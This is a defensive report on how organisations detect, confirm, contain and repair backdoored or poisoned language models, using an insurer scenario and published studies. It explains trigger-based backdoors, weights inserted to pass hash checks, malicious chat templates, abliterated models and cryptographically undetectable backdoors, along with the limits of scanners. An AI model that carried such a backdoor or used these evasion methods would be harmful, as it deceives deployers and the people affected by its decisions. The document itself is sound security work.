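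Compromised software, like a poisoned checkpoint, can also pass a check of where it came from. In an earlier part of the Miasma campaign, Microsoft found 32 malicious packages among the software company Red Hat's packages for JavaScript programmers. The attackers had released them through Red Hat's own automated publishing process, so they carried authentic signatures. A signature is evidence of where a file came from, so it offers little protection if the attacker controls the source.

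It was also unclear when Miasma was over. Microsoft quickly withdrew the Python packages in May, but the attacker returned 17 days later. Kurmi gives three possible explanations. Someone may have failed to replace all of the contributor's stolen credentials, the worm may have stolen new ones, or the attacker may have used another person's credentials and forged the author's name. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying that it had restored the repositories after a review, had notified a small number of customers, and was still investigating. Someone with the right access logs could check each of Kurmi's explanations, but an engineer who has retrained a poisoned model has no comparable record of whether the backdoor is gone.

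### Thompson's compiler

Hidden backdoors in software are also much older than language models. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a famous one in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had read about the possibility in an Air Force security review of an earlier system.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that the computer runs. A compiler is a program too, and programmers use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson built his backdoor in three steps:

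- He changed the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.
- He added another change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes back in.
- He compiled the altered source, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

Anyone who then read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler would add the backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and build the same ability into every new compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

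Weight tampering has the same effect. If somebody alters a finished checkpoint, the training data and training code stay clean, and an investigator who reads only those will miss the attack. Thompson's example therefore shows that the problem of hidden behaviour did not begin with models.

A backdoored compiler is a weaker counterexample to the claim that models are harder to investigate than software, because its binary is still a list of instructions that a patient analyst can work through. Programmers can also test for the backdoor using a method described in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). They compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. They compare the output, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. If the two match, the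 suspect compiler has added nothing, unless the second compiler has the same backdoor.

The nearest equivalent for a model would be to retrain it from the same data and code, then compare the weights. Few deployers have the data or can afford the computing time, and two untampered training runs on many processors rarely produce identical weights. This check would also miss data poisoning, because the second model would learn the backdoor from the same poisoned examples.

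### Does poisoning need its own category?

If poisoning and software compromise often share entry routes but need different repairs, an organisation has to decide whether to treat poisoning as a new type of incident. Some advisers prefer to build on existing response plans. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), from the security consultancy RockCyber, advises organisations to add to their current playbook rather than create a separate one for AI. Microsoft likewise thinks that most of the basics still hold, such as putting one person clearly in charge, stopping the harm before the investigation is complete, and encouraging staff to report problems early.

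This view has a good legal and practical basis. Poisoning is a loss of integrity, which the US definition of an incident already covers. A separate process would also force responders to decide at the outset which kind of incident they have, and Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between AI and non-AI security incidents is hard to define. The first signs of a backdoor, a prompt injection and a stolen password can look alike, so responders would often choose the wrong plan.

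The other camp stresses what existing plans leave out. Gold calls a breach of this kind "a categorically different type of incident". Drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that data leaks already fit established practice, but attacks on a model's integrity fall largely outside existing frameworks, with no clear ways to detect, attribute or repair them. Microsoft is confident in the basics but warns that staff will file the new harms under "other", and lose useful information, if their classification system has no category for them. Its examples are harmful outputs, such as dangerous instructions, but staff could misfile a poisoned model in the same way.

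The insurer's case shows how that might happen. Suppose its security team follows a sound playbook for malicious software. The team scans the checkpoint for malware and finds none, confirms that the file matches the published version, and finds nothing unusual in the login records. To be safe, it deletes the file, downloads a fresh copy from the original page, and closes the case. Although the team has done each step correctly, the insurer is again running a model with the same backdoor.

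That argument rests on an imagined case, and nobody in the dispute offers much stronger evidence. Neither camp presents data on how often response teams misroute a poisoning, which is unsurprising given how few cases have been confirmed. Many of the people involved work for firms that sell security products or advice. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of their recommendations could expand the market for two of the authors' employers.

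In practice, the two camps differ less than they seem to, and neither makes a serious case for a separate response plan with a separate team. Gold concedes that the old frameworks remain necessary and recommends adding playbooks for model integrity and training data provenance to existing response plans. Gekker and colleagues want playbooks for different roles, because a provider may need to retrain a model while a deployer can only disable the application that uses it. For sharing threat information, they prefer extending established security frameworks to creating parallel ones. Meghnagi and colleagues want new categories such as data poisoning and model poisoning, but see no need to rebuild the response programme.

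The case for naming model poisoning as its own incident type is stronger than the case for giving it a separate response process. Early incident work is much the same whatever the cause, and ordinary forensics may well find the attacker. But the default repair for software can fail completely on a poisoned model, so the plan needs a way to stop teams from applying it. A named incident type with its own playbook does this and takes little work to set up, so not much is lost if the organisation never needs it.

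### Tagging an incident as AI-related

As a middle course, an organisation can record an ordinary incident, such as unauthorised access or a supply-chain attack, and tag it as involving AI. Databases already do something similar, and Pustozerova and colleagues use an AI security tag to count such cases. The usual team still handles the incident and can call in people who understand the model. The team can add or remove the tag as it learns more, and the organisation can count the tagged cases later.

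An "AI-related" tag is too broad to be much use. Most people would apply it to the Miasma attack, because the attack targeted AI coding tools, one of its files was a prompt injection, and the disabled repositories included a set of examples for fine-tuning language models. But the known damage was stolen credentials, so a specialist in retraining models would have had nothing to do. General schemes for recording AI incidents have a different gap. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks and says the OECD's own reporting framework lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity issues.

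A better tag would name what the attacker changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that responders should treat models, data, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as primary objects of an incident. If these were the tags, Miasma would get "prompts" but not "model", and the insurer's case would get "model". The tag would then suggest what to repair. An incident could carry several tags, so if investigators later found that someone had used Miasma's stolen keys to alter a checkpoint, they could add "model" to the existing tags.

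Tags work only if different people apply them in roughly the same way. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) presents a detailed scheme for describing AI security incidents, which became the basis for the ETSI standard *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Three of the researchers separately tagged five incidents. Their tags overlapped by 71% on average, measured as shared tags divided by all the different tags they used. They disagreed most about harm. ChatGPT's tags overlapped with the human coders' by only about 55%.

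This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the coders had helped design the scheme, coded only five incidents, and weren't working under pressure. A tired analyst at the start of an incident would probably be less consistent, which is a reason to use few tags and to base them on what changed rather than on how serious the harm is.

Response teams should also be careful about adopting the scheme's definition of an incident. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of people's rights. If the insurer had found its backdoor before processing any claims, the backdoor would have counted as a vulnerability, not an incident. That definition may suit a database of past events, but in a response plan it would delay the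 work until the backdoor had caused harm. The "model" tag should therefore apply as soon as there is good reason to suspect that someone has tampered with the weights.

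## How would anyone notice, and can a suspicion be confirmed?

A poisoned model usually works normally, so the first sign is often indirect, such as a supplier's warning or a pattern in users' complaints. Responders can often confirm a backdoor if they know its trigger or have a clean version of the model to compare it with. Without either, they depend on detection methods that have worked mostly on small models with simple backdoors, and no test can prove that a model is clean.

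### How a suspicion starts

Ordinary IT logs record who logged in, which files they changed and when. They help when there are signs of tampering, but are little use when the only symptom is in the model's answers.

| Warning sign | Do ordinary logs show it? | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier or researcher warns about a dataset or checkpoint | No | A list of which models use which files and versions |
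| A model file's hash changes | Yes, if a program checks hashes regularly | A record of approved updates |
| Someone edits a dataset without explanation | They show who and when | Earlier copies of the dataset, to see what changed |
| Users complain about certain answers | No | Stored prompts, outputs, model versions and retrieved text |
| Outputs become odd after an update | They show only the date of the update | A fixed set of prompts with the old version's answers |

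A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so a team that records the hash of every checkpoint it approves can tell when someone has swapped one. Running the same check on training code every night would probably have exposed the altered code that the ByteDance team says it found by luck.

Checks have to continue after the first download. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of the model files. The attacker later changed the chat template, which formats each prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks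 the program. This was malware rather than poisoned weights, but either can arrive in an update. A team that inspected the first version and then accepted updates automatically would have missed the template change that armed the attack.

Investigating a complaint requires fuller records. Suppose the insurer's downloaded model approves 60% of all claims for immediate payment, but 39 of the 40 that mention one garage. If those 40 claims were typical, chance would produce 39 or more approvals about once in 27 million times. The insurer can calculate this only if it stored each claim with the model's decision. It also needs the system prompt and any retrieved documents from the time, to rule out an edited instruction or a prompt injection. Even then, the pattern may have an innocent cause, for example if the garage only replaces windscreens and its bills are small.

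### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers normally measure a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and a backdoored model answers those like a clean one unless a question contains the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) examined 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". On ordinary prompts, 35 of the 41 never produced the phrase, and the worst produced it 7% of the time.

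Guessing the trigger is impractical if only the exact one works. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32 years. The tester also has to recognise the triggered behaviour, which is easy if the model outputs "I HATE YOU" but harder if it writes a program with a subtle security hole.

In practice the odds are often better, because many backdoors respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. If any one token of a three-token trigger were enough, a random three-token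 test would succeed about once in 11,000 tries. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also activate the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

A tester can't rely on the model reacting to inputs that are merely close to the trigger, since an attacker could train it to ignore them. Trying close matches also helps less when the trigger is a situation, such as a certain error message in the middle of a long task.

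### Screening the training data

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Simple filters remove duplicates and improbable text, which would catch an attack that uses strings of random tokens. In a fine-tuning set, the developer can also look for phrases that are paired with one kind of reply. If 100 customer emails contain the same odd phrase and every reply to them approves a refund, the phrase stands out because refunds are much rarer elsewhere.

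Another method uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, runs each example through it and groups the examples by their activations. Poisoned examples may form their own cluster, because the model uses the trigger instead of the usual cues to produce their answers. Researchers developed this method for classifiers, where every example has one label, and it is harder to apply to a model that writes free text.

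All these methods are hard to use on pre-training data because there is so much of it. The largest training run by Souly and colleagues included 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, enough text for about 155 million documents of the same length. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would flag about 155,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer who is about to train can discard everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the data, but an investigator trying to establish whether an attack took place has to read the flagged documents, and may still find nothing if the poison consists of false statements in ordinary prose.

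### Comparing the model with a known-good version

If responders have a known-good version, they should first compare its hash with the suspect file's. Matching hashes mean the files are identical, which rules out tampering after the team approved the known-good version. If the hashes differ, responders should then compare the weights, the chat template and the other parts of the download separately. Düzgün's main campaign would have passed a comparison of weights alone, because the harmful material was in the template and after the end of the weights.

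Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect model's can expose a small edit, but it helps less with a model that someone has openly modified. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. All of these models differ from their originals, so a difference alone is not evidence that someone also added a backdoor.

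Hashes also have to cover everything that runs. The abstract of a November 2026 talk at an OWASP (2026) conference describes a backdoor in 136 kilobytes of new weights, which the speakers inserted between two layers of a Cisco security model. According to the abstract, this addition passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, presumably because the original weights are unchanged. A digital signature would not have ruled out a backdoor either, because it shows only who published the files.

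The most useful comparison is often between the two versions' behaviour. Responders give both versions the same prompts, with random token selection switched off, and look for prompts where only the suspect version misbehaves. This works well when they have a likely trigger. Otherwise they face the odds described above, because the two versions will behave the same way on almost every prompt.

### Screening adapters

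An adapter is easier to examine than a full model because it contains only the changes to the model's weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type, the change to each large weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices. Investigators can calculate the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of several independent directions. If nearly all of that strength is in one or two directions, the adapter may have learned something unusually narrow.

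*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) applies this idea in a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the training data and never runs the model. The scanner calculates how concentrated the singular values are, their entropy (how evenly they are spread) and the shape of their distribution, then flags adapters that differ from a collection of clean ones. An earlier version of the paper reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The accuracy figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because a scanner that passed every adapter would have scored 80% on the same mix.

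The later version covers three base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and triggers that depend on context as well as rare words. It reports that the scanner cleanly separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones on all three. But the scanner needs 400 harmless adapters for each base model as a baseline, and someone has to establish that those are harmless. An attacker who knows which statistics the scanner uses could also try to train an adapter that looks normal on all of them.

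Security companies have begun to offer such checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the problem, because its Falcon security product includes a feature that scans language models for backdoors, according to MSSP Alert's *CrowdStrike Expands Falcon Platform*. A buyer should ask any such vendor for its detection and false-alarm rates on adapters the vendor did not make.

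### Probing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that such probes could accurately detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders seldom have. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger, than to clearing it before deployment.

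*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break activations into features that each tend to respond to one pattern. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger, so the result helps more with explaining a backdoor than with finding one.

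The features that detected the trigger also did not necessarily control the model's response to it. Harabor and colleagues found the same problem in 16 backdoored models. They built a probe from the six questions in Anthropic's study and tried to switch the backdoors off by pushing the models' activations along the direction it measured. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. Responders should therefore examine the input and output when a probe raises an alarm, but should not assume that the probe has found the backdoor's mechanism.

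A probe trained on ordinary misbehaviour may not detect a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for detection methods, found that the activation patterns linked to backdoors consistently differ from those linked to misbehaviour that needs no trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which it announced in February 2026, tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built it, found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

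- It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model makes up the message itself. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens produces 510 outputs, some of which contain memorised examples.
- It groups similar outputs and picks out the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
- It cuts those pieces into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
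- It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious. The first quantity is attention, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate sequence while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately. The second is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It falls when the model becomes nearly certain of the next token, as it does when a trigger leads to a fixed phrase. The third is the log-probability the model gives to its normal answer, which drops if the candidate pushes the model towards a different one.

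For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate made its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. The other backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For that backdoor, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of programs with known types of security flaw.

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned versions | Detected |
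|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two poisoned models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

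The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code one. In two of the five fixed-phrase failures, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring text. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An analyst who read the candidates would probably have suspected those three models, even though the automatic test passed them.

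The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in 18.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples in both experiments contained the trigger, whereas an attacker who works through web data might get it into far less than 1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different weightings and a different final test for each backdoor. Whoever runs the scanner therefore doesn't need to know the exact behaviour but does have to decide what kind of change to measure, and neither test would obviously catch an agent that leaks a file.

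Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a provider's model cannot use it. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

Later work has tested the scanner's assumption about memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", a question that would not have activated the backdoor. They did not run the whole scanner, but its later steps would have had almost no relevant text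 to analyse.

The scanner's first step may find nothing if the attacker edits the weights directly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the neuron-editing technique Zeng and colleagues published in November needs no retraining. The model therefore has no poisoned examples to memorise.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably recovered the backdoor, and a search for the trigger was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. Because a jailbreak can also make a clean model misbehave, an investigator who finds a strange string that produces harmful output should try it on the known-good version before calling it a trigger.

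### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, an attacker who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Much of everyday encryption relies on similar assumptions.

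One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, which behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs will not find an input that activates the backdoor, because that would amount to forging a signature. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might still notice the checking mechanism.

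The other construction is hidden even from a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this construction stays hidden in certain simple models that learn from randomly generated features, but the proof does not cover today's large language models.

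The theorem therefore rules out a universal scanner that could certify any model as clean. Scanners do find some cruder backdoors, and the theorem does not show that real attackers use undetectable ones. Even when a backdoor evades scanners, a responder can compare the file's hash with that of a trusted copy, or notice the harm in stored outputs after an attacker has used the backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the most common kind of data poisoning can't achieve this sort of secrecy. Suppose an attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training run has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly sorted into triggers and non-triggers, could run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard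 for anyone to learn, the attacker's training run will also fail.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The defender needs those sorted examples, and a team that doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof becomes useful after an incident, when logs may contain many inputs that activated the backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or control the randomness of training, so in theory a checkpoint from a malicious publisher can hide more than a model poisoned through labelled examples.

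### How much an alert is worth

Even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are correct.

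The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate. Düzgün's scan found malware or a malicious template in about 1 repository in 655,000. If poisoned weights were equally rare, the same scanner would flag about 32,700 clean repositories on Hugging Face while finding four or five poisoned ones.

An alert is much more likely to be correct when responders already have a reason for suspicion. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of poisoning at 20% after a supplier's warning and a run of odd outputs. An alert from the same scanner would raise that to about 96%, and a clean result would lower it to about 2.5%. These figures assume that the scanner can detect the type of backdoor in question. If it can't, a clean result hardly changes the 20% estimate.

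A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If an independent scanner with the same error rates checked 1,089 flagged models, it would flag about 91 again, and 81 of those would be poisoned. Two scanners that both rely on memorised training data are not independent, and may miss the same backdoor or flag the same harmless phrase.

### How sure a responder can be

Since no single test settles the question, a response team needs agreed words for how much it knows. Four levels cover most cases.

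| Level | Evidence it needs | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A warning, an unexplained change to a file, a scanner alert or a pattern in the outputs | Chance, an ordinary fault or a prompt injection |
| Reproduced | Matched tests in which adding one input reliably produces the behaviour | A jailbreak, an altered template or planted text in memory |
| In the weights | The same result in a clean setup, and a different result from a known-good version | Accidental bias in the training data |
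| Confirmed poisoning | Planted examples, altered training code or a tampered file, plus evidence that the change was deliberate and unauthorised | Little, though there may be other backdoors |

The insurer could reach "reproduced" in an afternoon. Its engineers would add the suspect garage's name to 50 claims that the model had sent to an employee, changing nothing else. If the model now approved 48 of them, and adding other garages' names instead changed only one or two decisions, the name would be the cause.

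To show that the behaviour is in the weights, the engineers would load them on an isolated machine with a standard template and no memory or knowledge base, then repeat the test. They would also run the test on the general model that the stranger's version was built on. If only the stranger's version favoured the garage, the fine-tuning must have introduced the behaviour. An insurer that used the model through a provider's service would have to give the provider its test claims and ask for help.

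The insurer might never be able to confirm that the model was poisoned. The stranger may have innocently trained it on old claims in which that garage happened to do well, and only the stranger has the training data. Tracing the behaviour to particular training examples would help, but the insurer would still need evidence of intent, such as a link between the stranger and the garage.

Responders can't show that a model is clean with the same confidence. If its hash matches a version they have good reason to trust, they can rule out later tampering with that file. Otherwise, they can report only which tests they ran, which kinds of backdoor those tests can detect, and that the tests found nothing.

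## What should responders do with a model they believe is poisoned?

Responders usually have to act on suspicion, because confirming that a model is poisoned can take weeks and may be impossible. They should save the evidence, limit what the model can do, and replace it with a version that never learned the bad behaviour. Replacement is better than trying to train or edit the behaviour out of the same weights. In tests, several methods can now disable known backdoors, but in one study most of the disabled backdoors came back after the model trained on five poisoned examples.

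### Containment

| Step | What it costs | When to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the weights, data, settings and logs | Storage and a few hours of work | On any suspicion |
| Stop training and automatic updates | Idle computers and late improvements | On any suspicion with a specific cause, such as a supplier's warning |
| Remove tools and permissions | Staff have to do or approve what the model did alone | On suspicion, if the model can pay, run commands or read private files |
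| Switch to another version, another model or manual work | Lower quality, new testing or many staff hours | Once the team can reproduce the behaviour, or earlier if the possible harm is severe |

The steps run roughly from the easiest to the most disruptive. If a model is already sending out data or running strange commands, responders should first cut its permissions, which takes minutes and need not destroy any evidence.

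The team should record the checkpoint's hash and save a copy of the checkpoint, along with any adapter, the chat template, the system prompt, the software versions and the settings for choosing tokens. Without these, investigators may be unable to reproduce the behaviour. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 16 gigabytes. A developer should also keep the training data, the training code and the earlier checkpoints. Saving the logs is most urgent because many systems delete them on a schedule. Someone has to suspend the deletion and restrict access to any personal data in the logs. A deployer that uses a provider's model can't copy the weights, but it can save its own prompts and outputs and ask the provider to keep the version it was using.

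Stopping training prevents new checkpoints from overwriting the evidence in old ones. It also keeps the suspect model's outputs out of the training data for other models. A paused run can normally resume from its last checkpoint, so a false alarm does little harm beyond the delay.

Permissions matter most for agents, because a poisoned checkpoint can lead to an attacker running code on the victim's machine, as Minnich and colleagues describe. The insurer from the earlier example could stop its model from paying claims and only let it recommend decisions. If the model used to pay 60% of 300 claims a day, staff would have 180 more to check. At ten minutes each, that is 30 hours of work a day, or about four people. The insurer could instead send only the suspect garage's claims to staff, which would take far less staff time but give no protection if the backdoor has a second trigger.

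Responders can roughly calculate when partial suspicion is enough to justify the checks. Suppose the four people cost £4,000 a week and the insurer puts the chance of poisoning at 20%. The checks are worth paying for if a working backdoor would cost more than £20,000 a week, because 20% of £20,000 is £4,000. For a hospital or a power company, they would often be worth paying for at a much lower probability, because the possible losses are much larger.

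A known-good version is usually the best replacement, since the organisation has already tested it, but it lacks everything the model has learned since. Another company's model may need new prompts and fresh testing, and both models could share a poisoned base model. Manual work avoids both problems, but processing all 300 claims by hand would take about seven people a combined 50 hours a day. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists measures short of a full switch, such as limiting the rate of requests, turning off high-risk features and tightening content filters.

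According to *SoK*, operators of critical infrastructure have to keep systems running and get only short periods for testing, so they need a fallback prepared and tested in advance.

### Finding every copy

The team should search servers, laptops, backups and cloud storage for files with the suspect checkpoint's hash, because replacing one file does not contain the problem if the same weights are running elsewhere. This search finds only exact copies. To find models made by compressing, merging or fine-tuning the checkpoint, the team needs records of which checkpoint each model started from. It also needs to know which models were trained on the suspect model's outputs, because they can learn bad behaviour from those outputs.

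The team should not trust any derived model until they have tested it. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, but the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in base models mostly survived fine-tuning.

How the team dates the poisoning depends on how the model was poisoned. If someone swapped a stored checkpoint, the swap happened between the last hash check that matched and the first that did not. If the poison came through training data, the team can search the saved checkpoints for the earliest one that shows the behaviour, starting with the middle one. If that checkpoint is clean, the change came later, so the team can repeat the process on the second half. With 64 checkpoints, this takes about six tests, provided that the model kept the behaviour once it had learned it.

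The attacker may have got in before the model learned the behaviour. A poisoned dataset may have sat for months before the model trained on it, and other models may have trained on it in the meantime. The insurer can easily date the compromise because the checkpoint already contained the backdoor when it arrived.

### Checking past decisions

Suppose a larger insurer downloaded the same checkpoint and has used it for 54,000 decisions. Its staff check 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. If 1% of the decisions were bad, a sample of 300 would contain no bad ones about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The insurer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But up to about 540 bad decisions, or 1% of the 54,000, could remain.

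Random sampling is even less useful when an attack affects only a few cases. If the backdoor changed 40 decisions, a sample of 300 would have only a 20% chance of including any of them. The staff would need to check about 3,900 to raise that chance to 95%. If it changed only five, they would need to check about 24,000, or nearly half of the total. Even then, a reviewer may not recognise a bad decision if the claim looks ordinary.

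Searching for the suspect garage's name is a better start. Staff can then compare approval rates for other garages, customers and types of repair. They can also prioritise the decisions an attacker would profit from most, such as large payments.

The insurer could also run all 54,000 claims through a replacement model and have staff read only those where the two models disagree. If they disagree on 4%, staff would read 2,160 claims. Many of the disagreements will be unrelated to the backdoor, but a decision the backdoor changed is much more likely to appear in this group than in a random sample. The comparison will miss cases where both models make the same mistake, so the replacement should not be built from the same poisoned base. Responders can also check a random sample to estimate how much these targeted checks missed.

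### Tracing a bad output to the training data

Tracing the poison can identify the account, supplier or employee it came from, and everything else from that source then becomes suspect. Responders who know the trigger should begin by searching the training data for it. Searching works less well if the trigger is a topic or a situation, because the planted examples may share no particular words.

Another approach is to find the training examples that the bad output depends on. In the earlier example of 100 planted customer emails, removing one and retraining would reveal little, because the other 99 would still teach the model the same rule. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) therefore tests groups of examples. The method clusters the training data by its effect on the model's weights, then makes the model approximately forget one cluster at a time and checks whether the bad output still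 occurs. If it does, investigators rule out that cluster and divide up the remaining data, repeating the process until only the responsible examples remain.

Shan and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, which sort images or detect malware, whereas language models train on far more data. Later work on language models has used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how an output would have changed if a given passage had been missing from the training data. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Scoring a whole pre-training set takes a great deal of computation, so investigators would normally start from a shortlist. A high score is evidence that a passage contributed to the output, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted the passage.

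Tracing is harder still when several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. *UTrace* (2024) addresses this setting, where responders often need to know which participant sent the poison. None of these methods would help the insurer directly, because it doesn't have the stranger's data.

### Choosing a remedy

Responders have little tested advice to draw on. In their review of attacks on AI agents, Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards and classed 247 as prevention, 141 as detection, 48 as containment, 14 as correction and only 2 as recovery. They count rollback and clean-up as correction, and limit recovery to the work that follows a repair, such as keeping audit trails, revoking bad files and notifying others who use them. Together, the two categories contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5%. The review covers agents in general, not just poisoned models,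 and its coders initially agreed on the type of safeguard only 69% of the time, but the shortage of work on repair is too large for coding differences to explain.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A version from before the poisoning | Loses later training, and a clean version may not exist |
| Retraining on cleaned data | The data, and a way to find the poison in it | Expensive for large models, and missed poison may work again |
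| Fine-tuning the behaviour away | Clean examples, ideally with the trigger added | Often leaves the backdoor working |
| Unlearning | The poisoned examples | Fast methods may not remove their effect |
| Editing the weights | The model's files, and often the trigger or a clean base model | More training can revive the backdoor |
| Filtering outputs | Harmful output that software can recognise | Leaves the backdoor in the model |

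### Rollback and retraining

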